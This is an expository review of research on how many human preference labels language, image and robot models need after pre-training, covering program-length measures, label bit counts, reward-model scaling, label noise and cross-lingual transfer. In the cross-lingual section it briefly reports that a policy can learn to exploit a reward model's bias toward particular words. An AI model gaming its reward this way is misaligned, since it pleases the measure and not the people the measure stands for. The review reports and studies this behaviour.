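Text takes fewer bits to store than its length suggests, because the program uses the model itself to compress it. A token with a probability of one half under the model takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A long example can therefore take few bits if the model predicts it well. Weights take 16 bits each in most of the programs.

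### How short the programs were

The researchers tested Olmo3, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. They used versions from the end of the first stage of pre-training, before any training on more specialised data. By themselves, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo3-32B to reach 72.2%.

Even that figure may overstate how much information the model needed. The shortest programs were mostly prompt programs, whose script takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, only 654 bits were left for the compressed prompt.

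Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph, and even the largest programs did not improve on this substantially. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as the entire short program. A model can therefore reach strong performance with a short program and still benefit from a lot more training.

In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.63 to 34.43. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable rules such as not using commas, the models needed programs of slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. Prompt programs gave the best results at the shortest lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths and weights programs at the longest.

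Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran the same methods on models with random weights. Olmo3-7B's best score on GSM8K was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random model probably reached 26.6% because some of the rules are easy to satisfy. For example, gibberish without commas follows the rule against using commas.

The GSM8K comparison is another controlled test of pre-training, this time using example answers. Even after training on all 395,000 worked problems in the training set, the random network could solve almost no problems. The learning rates were suited to fine-tuning, so better settings might have helped it somewhat. The random network never came close to a score of 67.6%, so the number of examples that pre-training saves at that score can't be calculated.

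Later training let SmolLM3 reach a higher score on GSM8K with a much shorter program. Before it, the score levelled off at 58.4%, and only once the program reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. After supervised fine-tuning and other post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This training had included material from the GSM8K training set and examples of the IFEval rules, so some of the improvement may come from training on the same kinds of questions. The researchers also tested translation and e-SNLI, partly to separate out this effect.

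### Replies to the critics

This framework answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because the hypothesis now has to be stated for a particular target score. A small program may be enough to score 72% on a task, while scoring 78% takes a large one. The answer is fair, but it changes the hypothesis, since Zhou and colleagues had suggested that a small set of examples would be sufficient and that more of the same would add little. The new version is that "relatively small" programs achieve "relatively high" scores on many tasks. It is also harder to refute, because it doesn't specify how small, how high or how many.

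It also rules out a narrower test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial if training only the model's output layer can recover it. By this standard, reasoning is not superficial. But the output layer is a poor place to look for a small change because it has so many weights. In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, a layer that turns 1,280 features into scores for 50,257 tokens has about 64 million weights, or about a billion bits at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B for GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than others they had found.

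### What a short program leaves open

All the measured lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program could exist that nobody has found. Finding one would strengthen the claim that a short program is enough to adapt a pre-trained model to a task, but the uncertainty makes comparisons between models less reliable. The drop from 50 billion bits to about 10,000 after SmolLM3's later training could partly be due to the researchers' methods being bad at finding short programs for the earlier version.

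Nobody has also measured the information in a model, I(T_δ; θ), because nobody knows the shortest program that solves the task without being given a model. One such program would contain a complete copy of Olmo3-7B, which takes up about 112 billion bits, but a much shorter one might exist.

The definition also leaves out computing time. A short program can play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, although it would never finish in practice. Similarly, a short program with access to a base model could in principle practise for years and gain abilities that the base model lacked. The programs in these experiments did nothing so extreme, and a prompt program doesn't train the model at all, so the short prompts are good evidence that the base model already had the ability.

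For label counts, the most important distinction is between how much space a good change to the model takes to store and how many examples it takes to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program. A LoRA adapter may be small, but they trained theirs on the full dataset, and the program's length doesn't include those examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues' intrinsic dimension has the same limitation, because a solution with a few hundred adjustable numbers may still take thousands of examples to find. Data programs come closer to measuring what a developer has to collect, because their length includes the examples.

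Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers of 16 bits each (208 bits in total), shared across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, whereas training the same number of parameters on worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

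The 15-point gain is uncertain because, elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues give the model's score before this training as 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation. Harder tests give better evidence. Training 13 numbers on a more difficult set of problems raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

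Finding this change took much more feedback than the 208 bits needed to store it. The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so a program checked 90,000 answers. A research page by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with very few trainable parameters often gives poor results because the rewards are sparse. Its researchers first train a model without that restriction, then compress what it learned into a few kilobytes.

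### How many bits preference labels contain

A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among four carries at most 2. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 four-way choices for each style task, which supplied at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Their 60,000 four-way choices for summarisation supplied at most 120,000 bits.

This limit follows from counting. Suppose everything except the labels is fixed, including the base model, the prompts, the answers people compare, the training code and its random numbers. Each of the 5,000 choices has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^5,000, or 2^10,000, possible sets of labels. Training can therefore produce at most that many different policies, and the labels select one of them. Everything else that distinguishes the policy from random weights has to come from the base model, the unlabelled text and the decisions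 built into the training code.

The reinforcement learning that followed doesn't raise the limit, because the reward model's scores contained no new human judgements.

Rankings carry more information per prompt, though less than the number of pairs suggests. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them supplies at most about 18.5 bits, even though it produces 36 pairs. Many of those pairs are redundant, since someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. By this count, the rankings for InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts supplied at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits.

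Real labels supply less than the maximum because people make mistakes. If a labeler is right 84% of the time (the rough estimate from InstructGPT's agreement figures), and either answer is equally likely to be better, each label supplies about 0.37 bits of information about which one is. 5,000 such labels would supply about 1,800 bits.

Other kinds of training data contain far more information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pre-training text contains about 3 bits per token. At that rate, LIMA's 750,000 tokens contain about 2.25 million bits, more than 200 times the maximum for 5,000 four-way choices. A strong base model would already predict much of that text, which lowers the figure, and many of the remaining bits describe wording that doesn't matter. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why training on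 worked solutions needs larger changes to the weights than training on rewards. Nothing in a solution marks which features made it correct, so the model has to learn them all, whereas a reward depends only on the result.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the same kind of count for automatically checked answers. It assumes one bit per attempt, so a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store those bits. In the company's experiments, adapters of this size learned as well as full fine-tuning.

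Having so few bits limits how much people can specify through their labels, but not how much the model's behaviour can change. A single bit can switch a model from one complex behaviour to another, and long practice can build new abilities out of old ones, as the chess example suggests. Some people conclude from the bit count that training can only bring out behaviour the base model already has, but the count doesn't prove this. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes their argument and discusses why reinforcement learning still works so well.

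### Cheap access survives, early saturation doesn't

The hypothesis holds up in the sense that a pre-trained model needs little further information to perform well. The Olmo3-7B network reached 67.6% on GSM8K with pre-training but only 1.1% without it, and a 545-byte program was enough for the larger Olmo3 to reach 72.2%. These results are for tasks with checkable answers, but Lin and colleagues found something similar for open-ended questions, using a prompt of about a thousand tokens.

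A few examples are roughly enough to take a model as far as it can go on style and format, but not on every task. Raghavendra and colleagues found that improvements in these two areas leveled off after about 100 examples. Similarly, 5,000 preference labels did as well as 20,000 on the 2019 style tasks. On reasoning, more examples kept helping, and even Olmo3-32B needed hundreds of times more bits to gain its last few points.

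Even if bringing out an ability the model already has takes little information, preference labels can do it only if they help training find the right change. 5,000 noisy comparisons contain roughly 1,800 bits, more than the 654 that may have been enough to prompt Olmo3-32B. But that prompt was about mathematics, whereas labels contain information only about how the compared answers differ. If both answers to a problem are wrong but one is better written, the label helps teach good writing, and no number of such labels will provide any information about how to get the answer right.

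## On which text tasks are a few thousand labels enough?

A few thousand labels seem to be enough for style, and for telling a good chatbot answer from an obviously worse one. Reward models keep getting better at judging facts and mathematics with far more data, and they can fail completely in a language that barely appears in the pre-training text. The evidence is patchy because few experiments vary only the number of human labels on one text task. Ziegler and colleagues ran one on style in 2019 and found no measurable gain beyond 5,000 labels. Most later studies compare whole datasets, which differ in content and quality as well as size.

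### Helpful and harmless answers

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on each of four sets of human feedback, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Their own dataset, HelpSteer2, has 10,681 pairs. HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected in 2022 to make a chatbot helpful and harmless, has roughly ten times as many. The other two are Open Assistant, a multilingual collection, and HelpSteer2's predecessor, HelpSteer (2023), which has 37,120 rated answers. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs in which each reward model scored the better answer higher, where guessing would give 50%.

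| Feedback used | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 |

On ordinary chat, every dataset was good enough, and the smallest did no better than the others. The large differences were in the other categories. On safety, for example, the model trained on HH-RLHF did worse than the one trained on HelpSteer2, even though HH-RLHF includes many comparisons about harmlessness and HelpSteer2 has no separate rating for it.

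HelpSteer2 has few preference pairs, but building it required many more ratings. At least three people rated every answer on five scales, and two more joined if the three disagreed strongly. If the finished dataset keeps three people's ratings for each of its 21,362 answers, it contains about 64,000 sets of ratings. Wang et al. and their contractor threw out about half of what they collected, so the total was probably nearer 130,000. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the finished dataset, partly because the guidelines became clearer and partly because answers that people disagreed about were removed.

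The four datasets also differ in which models wrote the answers and in whether people rated the answers or chose between them. So the comparison shows that a small, carefully made dataset can beat a large one, but it doesn't show how many labels the task needs.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 new pairs for NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. They used two harder tests: RM-Bench, where the wrong answer may contain only a small error, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. With 9,125 pairs from HelpSteer2, the reward model scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. With all 40,476 new pairs, more than four times as many, it scored 78.5% and 68.9%, gains of 1.2 and 0.3 points.

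But these few thousand pairs were added to a great deal of earlier feedback. For Llama 3, Meta reported using 10 million samples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe prompts and answers, yet the reward model they trained only on programming questions scored 89.8% on RM-Bench's safety pairs. It can't have learned much about harmful requests from comparing pieces of code, so most of this ability probably came from Meta's earlier training.

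### Facts, mathematics and code

The Skywork team trained reward models on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 twice, first with about 80,000 pairs and later with 26 million. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the safety score on RewardBench 2 rose only from 93.3% to 96.7%. Factual accuracy rose from 69.9% to 84.6%, mathematics from 62.8% to 77.6%, and following precise instructions from 42.5% to 66.2%. The later labels were also better, so we can't attribute these gains to their number alone. But a model of this size could clearly learn more about correctness than it did from the first 80,000 pairs.

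There was also still room to improve on general helpfulness. The earlier model predicted 62.1% of about 16,000 choices that people made between chatbot answers, and the later one predicted 77.3%. The near-plateau in the HelpSteer experiments may therefore be partly due to the tests or the kind of pairs used.

For expert judgement, the best evidence comes from one part of HelpSteer3, which has 4,918 pairs on science, engineering and mathematics, labelled by annotators with degrees in relevant subjects. A reward model trained on these pairs alone scored 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, almost exactly the same as one trained on the full dataset. On RM-Bench's mathematics pairs it scored 79.9%, while a model trained on the 35,558 pairs from the other parts scored 75.8%. Adding less relevant pairs can evidently make a reward model worse, though these differences are only a few points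 and training runs vary. The result also covers subjects with fairly definite answers, so it's a poor guide to how many labels a lawyer's or a therapist's judgement would take.

Results were poor for code. Wang and colleagues had people with software engineering experience compare 8,857 pairs of programming answers. A model trained only on these comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, hardly better than guessing. Every published score on that part is a multiple of 1/42, so it seems to contain only 42 pairs, which would make the standard error about eight points. But the model also scored only 65.5% on RM-Bench's code pairs, while the model trained on science scored 68.5%.

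The researchers suspect that this is because they told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. This explanation fits the code-only model's RM-Bench scores, which were 94.0% on pairs where the right answer was also longer or better formatted and 52.2% on pairs where the wrong answer was. Several thousand labels were plenty for learning what a tidy answer looks like, but more labels of the same kind would not have helped the model find bugs.

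Scores on such tests are also an uncertain guide to a reward model's usefulness in training. Among the HelpSteer3 reward models that output only a score, without first writing a critique, the one trained on the 8,063 pairs in languages other than English did best on RM-Bench, at 82.4%. Training with it raised a policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 69.8. A policy trained with the reward model for English, science and code reached 87.0, although that reward model had scored lower on RM-Bench and was swayed more by longer answers. Either RM-Bench fails to measure something that matters in training, or Arena Hard gives too much credit for length and formatting.

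### Three dataset sizes, six models

*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) did vary the number of pairs while keeping the type of pair the same. The study used vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Each pair in its dataset, VaPR, contains a correct answer and a copy that GPT-4o edited to make it wrong, for example by changing "four planes" to "six planes". People didn't choose between the answers, but they checked a sample of 500 and found that 97% met the researchers' criteria. Generating all 30,000 pairs cost about $300.

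The researchers trained six models with DPO. The table gives the models' scores on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions. GPT-4 grades each answer relative to a reference answer, so scores can exceed 100.

| Model | Before | 3,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.8 | 69.9 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
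| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.1 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101.4 | 100.6 | 100.8 | 101.5 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B made 45% of its total gain with the first 3,000 pairs and 84% with the first 10,000. Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, made only 8% of its gain with the first 3,000 and most of it after the first 10,000. The Qwen2.5 models got slightly worse at first and ended up about where they had started. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that stronger models need more supervision to change their behaviour. A simpler possibility is that stronger models already avoided most of the errors in the small set, so they had little to gain from it.

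More training steps may also explain some of the gain from 3,000 to 30,000 pairs. With 32 pairs in each batch, one pass through 3,000 pairs takes 94 steps, while one pass through 30,000 takes 938. If every model made the same number of passes, the model with 30,000 pairs also trained for ten times as many steps. Training on the same 3,000 pairs for 938 steps would show how much of the gain came from new pairs.

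Training on 30,000 pairs changed each model's score by at most 0.8 points on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge with questions about images.

### What label noise costs

People make mistakes, and we can estimate how many extra labels it takes to outweigh them. Suppose one of two answers is better and each rater picks it with probability p. Count a correct choice as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average label is then 2p − 1, and averaging n labels leaves a random error of at most about 1/√n. To keep the signal a fixed number of times larger than the error, the number of labels has to grow as

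n ∝ 1 / (2p − 1)²

This gives 1/0.64, or about 1.6, for raters who are right 90% of the time, and 1/0.04, or 25, for raters who are right 60% of the time, so the less accurate raters need about 16 times as many labels. The true ratio can be higher, because accurate raters' labels also vary less. For example, a majority vote of three 90% raters is right 97% of the time, and matching that takes about 90 votes from 60% raters.

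We rarely know p, but we can often measure how often two raters agree. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², and rearranging gives

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)²

So the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2a − 1). *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) lists agreement rates of 63% for English summaries, 67% for Spanish ones, and 63% and 66% in two studies of chatbot answers. If raters' mistakes are random, a task with 63% agreement needs 3.8 times as many labels as it would with perfect raters, and one with the 72.6% agreement of InstructGPT's labelers needs 2.2 times as many. The sixteenfold increase applies only in an extreme case, since raters who are right 60% of the time agree on just 52% of pairs.

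By the same formula, asking three people about every pair wastes labels if good prompts are easy to get. When raters agree 63% of the time, a majority of three cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 1.9 but triples the labels per pair. HelpSteer2 also used its repeated ratings to identify unreliable annotators and ambiguous questions.

That matters because the formula covers only random mistakes. If most raters favour the longer answer whether or not it's better, more labels make the reward model more confident in the same error. This would help explain why, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs from public datasets to the training data did not improve on the model trained on the original seed data. Random mistakes should have slowed the improvement but not prevented it.

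Curated data did help. In an early version of the project, about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the 16 million then in the mixture) were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. When the team reversed the labels on pairs it had discarded and added those pairs back, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were therefore probably wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards, though the team did not have people check the labels.

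The reward model's score depends heavily on how people do the checking. It rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators looked only at the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they were also given a description of what a good answer to that question needed. It reached 74.2 when they also had to follow a detailed protocol, using search engines to check facts and AI tools to run code. In a related experiment, filtering by AI alone added 0.1 points.

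### Languages that are scarce in pre-training

A reward model may need no preference labels in a language it can interpret. Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a policy's answers in another. For summaries, they tried every pairing of German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the best cases, people preferred the improved policy's answers more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the policy's own language. They suggest that a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's bias toward particular words, and that this is harder when the words belong to a different language.

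*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports that reward models trained only on English preferences did better on a multilingual test than those trained on the target language. Using the English-trained models raised win rates by an average of 9.5% across four other languages.

Bodo, a language of north-east India, is a much harder case. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) translated a request for help with hotwiring cars, along with a safe and an unsafe answer, into Hindi and Bodo. An 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 against −3.64. Across many such pairs, the Bodo scores for safe and unsafe answers largely overlapped. Bodo, unlike Hindi, is not well represented in Llama's pre-training text. Poor translations could account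 for some of the failure, but the same preference training didn't carry over equally to both languages.

Ghosal and colleagues improved the scores without retraining the reward model by putting examples of good and bad answers from related, better-resourced languages before each question. This raised a smaller Llama model's accuracy in Bodo by 12.8%, which suggests that the model already contained some of the relevant knowledge but could not easily use it. The method still needs some answers in the target language that people have marked as good or bad.

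*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports gains in Bengali, Swahili and Thai from preferences that a Llama 3 model had learned in English, so the boundary is not simply between common and rare languages, though all three have far more written text than Bodo.

A model also has to write the language well, and English labels can't teach it which Danish sentences are ungrammatical. *SAGA* (2026) needed no human preference labels to improve writing in Nordic languages, because software could compute a reward from a grammatical parser and the variety of words used. It trained the policy with DPO on pairs of the policy's own answers whose rewards differed enough. Native speakers confirmed that the writing improved, and a model trained on Danish also wrote more fluent Swedish.

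### One person's preferences

Nobody is likely to supply 5,000 labels about their own tastes. People in *PERSONAJUDGE* took just under a minute to make a plain choice, so 5,000 labels would take about 80 hours.

Some evidence suggests that models represent differences between groups of people. Galatolo and Beloucif used PRISM, a dataset that records each annotator's background, and grouped its conversations by the annotators' location and age. Linear probes separated preferred from rejected answers about as well within these groups as on standard datasets. This is encouraging for a community with few labels, but people of the same age in the same country still disagree about a lot, and the experiment didn't test individuals.

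A model that has had no preference training may also be a better starting point. In Llama 3.2 1B, the internal representations of preferred and rejected PRISM answers were closer together after preference training than before. Galatolo and Beloucif take this as a sign that tuning a model to one set of preferences makes it worse at recognising others. If so, the instruction-tuned models that need few extra labels for ordinary helpfulness could be poor starting points for someone with unusual tastes.

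### Label counts in recent open recipes

Published training sets from 2025 and 2026 differ enormously in size, mostly because people judged only some of the pairs.

| Source | Preference pairs | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | 40,476 | Three to five people per pair |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million | Mostly AI, guided by human labels |
| Wadhawan and colleagues | 30,000 | GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers |
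| *SAGA* | Pairs of the model's own answers | A parser and a measure of word variety |

The first stage of the Skywork project produced about 1 million pairs, some labelled by people and the rest by AI. The second stage supplied most of the 26 million pairs in the final mixture and used no new human labels, so human-labelled pairs make up at most about 4% of it. HelpSteer3 has three judgements per pair, which makes at least 120,000 labels, far more than a few thousand.

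Developers of the largest models publish less about their data. Meta disclosed more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, but for Llama 3 it gave only a combined figure of 10 million samples. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025.

### What the successful cases have in common

Where a few thousand labels were enough, the base model probably already represented the quality raters were judging, the raters mostly agreed about it, and the model could already sometimes produce good answers. These conditions fit the theory, but experiments have tested some of them much more than others.

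The Bodo experiment partly tested whether existing representations are needed, since it kept the same reward model and changed only the language. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use linear probes to measure how well a base model already separates good answers from bad ones on many tasks, then count the labels each task needs.

The Skywork experiment on checking methods comes closest to testing how agreement affects the number of labels needed. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs, and the more careful methods produced better reward models. But the team didn't measure how often its annotators were right (p), so the experiment can't confirm that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2p − 1)². An easy way to check would be to reverse a known share of clean labels at random and count how many more labels the reward model then needs.

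No one has yet tested with human preference labels whether the model must already be able to produce good answers. The evidence for this requirement comes from calculations about coverage and from mathematics problems that a program can mark. VaPR's flat scores on college-level knowledge are consistent with it, but VaPR's preference pairs were mostly about what was visible in an image, so they contained little information about such knowledge. A proper test would need several base models that judge answers to a task equally well but differ in how often they produce good answers themselves.

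## Does the saving hold for images, robots and games?

The clearest saving outside text comes from simulated robots, where a reward model pre-trained on related tasks needed about a twentieth of the usual comparisons. However, its pre-training used a huge number of comparisons labelled by a program. Starting from a pre-trained model is known to work for images, but developers almost always do it, so there is very little evidence about how many labels it saves. A video-game experiment comes close to testing whether the starting model must already show the behaviour people want.

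### Scoring pictures with models trained on captions

An image scorer takes a prompt and a picture and predicts how much people will like the result. Developers usually build one on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, or on a similar network. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and its training makes the two lists similar when a caption belongs to a picture. Comparing the lists therefore gives a rough measure of whether a picture matches a prompt, before anyone has labelled a preference. But people also care about other qualities, and a portrait that matches its prompt perfectly may still show a hand with six fingers.

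In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts from real users. This took two months and produced 136,892 pairs. The researchers built their scorer on BLIP, another network pre-trained on captioned pictures, and added a small network that turns BLIP's features into one number. They trained it with the same Bradley-Terry loss that text reward models use. The table shows the percentage of human choices that different versions of the scorer predicted on 466 held-out prompts. The table's pair counts are estimates, based on an average of about 15 pairs per prompt.

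| Training prompts | Pairs | Built on CLIP | Built on BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | – | 63.1 |
| 2,000 | 31,000 | – | 63.2 |
| 4,000 | 62,000 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| 8,000 | 123,000 | 63.0 | 65.1 |

The BLIP scorer made 72% of its total gain with the first 1,000 prompts. Ranking six pictures gives at most about 9.5 bits and a four-way choice at most 2, so 1,000 rankings contain about as much information as the 5,000 four-way choices that were enough for GPT-2's style tasks.

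Seven thousand more rankings raised the scorer's accuracy by only two points. Label noise can't fully explain the small gain. The annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so under the same rough assumptions as for text, a perfect predictor would match about 78% of the labels, and the scorer was still well short of that.

With 1,000 prompts, the BLIP scorer did as well as the CLIP scorer did with 8,000. Switching to the better base model improved the scorer about as much as collecting eight times as many rankings. But the two networks differ in design as well as in pre-training, and a small change in either score would change the factor of eight considerably. Both networks were pre-trained, so the comparison doesn't show how one with random weights would have done.

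Xu and colleagues also found that the scorer overfitted quickly and improved when they froze some of BLIP's layers. This fits the idea that labels are mostly needed to pick out a direction among features the pre-trained model already has.

Another widely used scorer, the Human Preference Score (HPS), is a fine-tuned CLIP model. Its second version used about 800,000 human choices, far more than the few thousand that seemed enough for some text tasks.

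### Tuning the image generator

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. PPO and DPO both require the probability of the model's finished output, which is easy to compute for a language model but not for a diffusion model.

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using the scorer's gradient directly. Their method runs the generator to a random step between 30 and 40 out of 40, predicts the finished picture from there, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise that picture's score. They chose this range because the scorer can't reliably tell good pictures from bad ones before step 30. They also kept training the generator on ordinary captioned pictures, which, like the KL penalty, discourages it from drifting too far.

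Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO instead. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, appears in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) as a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise that a program has added to a real picture. Let e_θ(A) be the squared error of that prediction for picture A, and e_ρ(A) the error of the model that training started from. Diffusion-DPO uses the improvement in this error in place of DPO's log-ratio. In simplified form, the loss is

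loss = −log σ(κ [(e_ρ(A) − e_θ(A)) − (e_ρ(B) − e_θ(B))])

where A is the picture people preferred and κ is a constant. Suppose both errors start at 0.20, and training lowers the error on A to 0.18 and raises the error on B to 0.21. The difference in brackets is then 0.03. With κ at 50, the implied probability that people prefer A has risen from 50% to about 82%.

Wallace and colleagues trained on about 850,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated pictures. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares a newer method with Diffusion-DPO and three other preference methods on the same dataset. Every model started from a pre-trained generator, either Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. Even a toy experiment in the paper begins by pre-training a small network. The pictures in Pick-a-Pic also came from pre-trained generators.

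These results show that starting from a pre-trained model is usual, but they don't measure how many labels it saves. A random start would make little sense for the generator, because a random network outputs noise. Diffusion-DPO only trains the network to improve more on the preferred image than on the rejected one, and it could meet that goal by getting worse at both, but more so on the rejected one. A scorer could easily be trained from scratch for comparison. The result is hard to guess, though with 800,000 choices such a scorer might do reasonably well.

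### Exploring before the first label

Nobody has a collection of robot movements comparable to the text on the web, so researchers have had to pre-train on other things, such as data from the robot's own exploration.

At the start of training, a simulated robot moves at random, and a person who compares two clips of twitching can't provide much useful information. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the robot explore before collecting any labels. During this stage, it earns a reward for reaching states that are unlike those it has already visited:

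r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here, s describes the robot's current position and movement, and s_k is the k-th most similar state in its records. After 10,000 timesteps of this pre-training, the robot produces more varied clips. The reward model still starts from random weights, so it gets better pairs to compare but no features.

A program labelled the comparisons in most of the experiments. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues re-implemented Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method and gave it at least as many comparisons, but it performed worse than its own equivalent trained on the true reward.

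Part of the difference came from PEBBLE's reuse of the robot's past experience, which it rescores whenever the reward model changes. This alone improved results significantly on a task with a four-legged robot. Adding exploration then sped up learning and improved final performance, with the same 1,400 comparisons. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

Lee and colleagues then taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using 50 comparisons they labelled themselves, where the 2017 work had used 900. The learning algorithm had also changed, so the difference doesn't measure how many labels exploration alone saves.

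### Learning from bad behaviour

In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) pre-train the reward model itself on data that most researchers would throw away. Their method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), first records 50,000 steps of a robot acting at random. Random behaviour gets almost no reward on most robot tasks, so SDP labels every step with the lowest possible reward. Some of these labels are wrong, but usually not by much. By training on them, the reward model learns to recognise failure before any person has given feedback.

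SDP also trains the robot briefly on the same data. This changes the robot's behavior, so the first clips people compare show something other than the failures the reward model has already been trained on. In an experiment where people gave feedback as numerical ratings, SDP worked less well without either of these steps.

The researchers added SDP to four existing preference-learning methods, including PEBBLE, on nine simulated tasks. In 23 of the 36 combinations, SDP significantly improved either the speed of learning or the final performance, and it never made either significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about two such improvements. In three further tests, bad data from a related task worked about as well as data from the task itself. For example, recordings of a robot learning to stand helped it learn to walk.

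Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, most of whom had some expertise in AI. Participants trained simulated robots using both SDP and PEBBLE, with 40 comparisons for one task and 48 for the other. On each task, SDP did significantly better on at least one of the same two measures. The researchers also surveyed 45 preference-learning studies and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

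SDP and its controls always had the same number of comparisons, so the results show better performance from a fixed number of labels. We can't convert that into a number of labels saved.

### Pre-training on related tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, come much closer to measuring the saving. They pre-trained a reward model on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening windows and pushing blocks, and then used it to learn six new tasks.

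Their method uses an algorithm called MAML, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. If ψ is the reward model's weights, D_i is the set of comparisons for task i and L is the Bradley-Terry loss, pre-training minimises

Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i)

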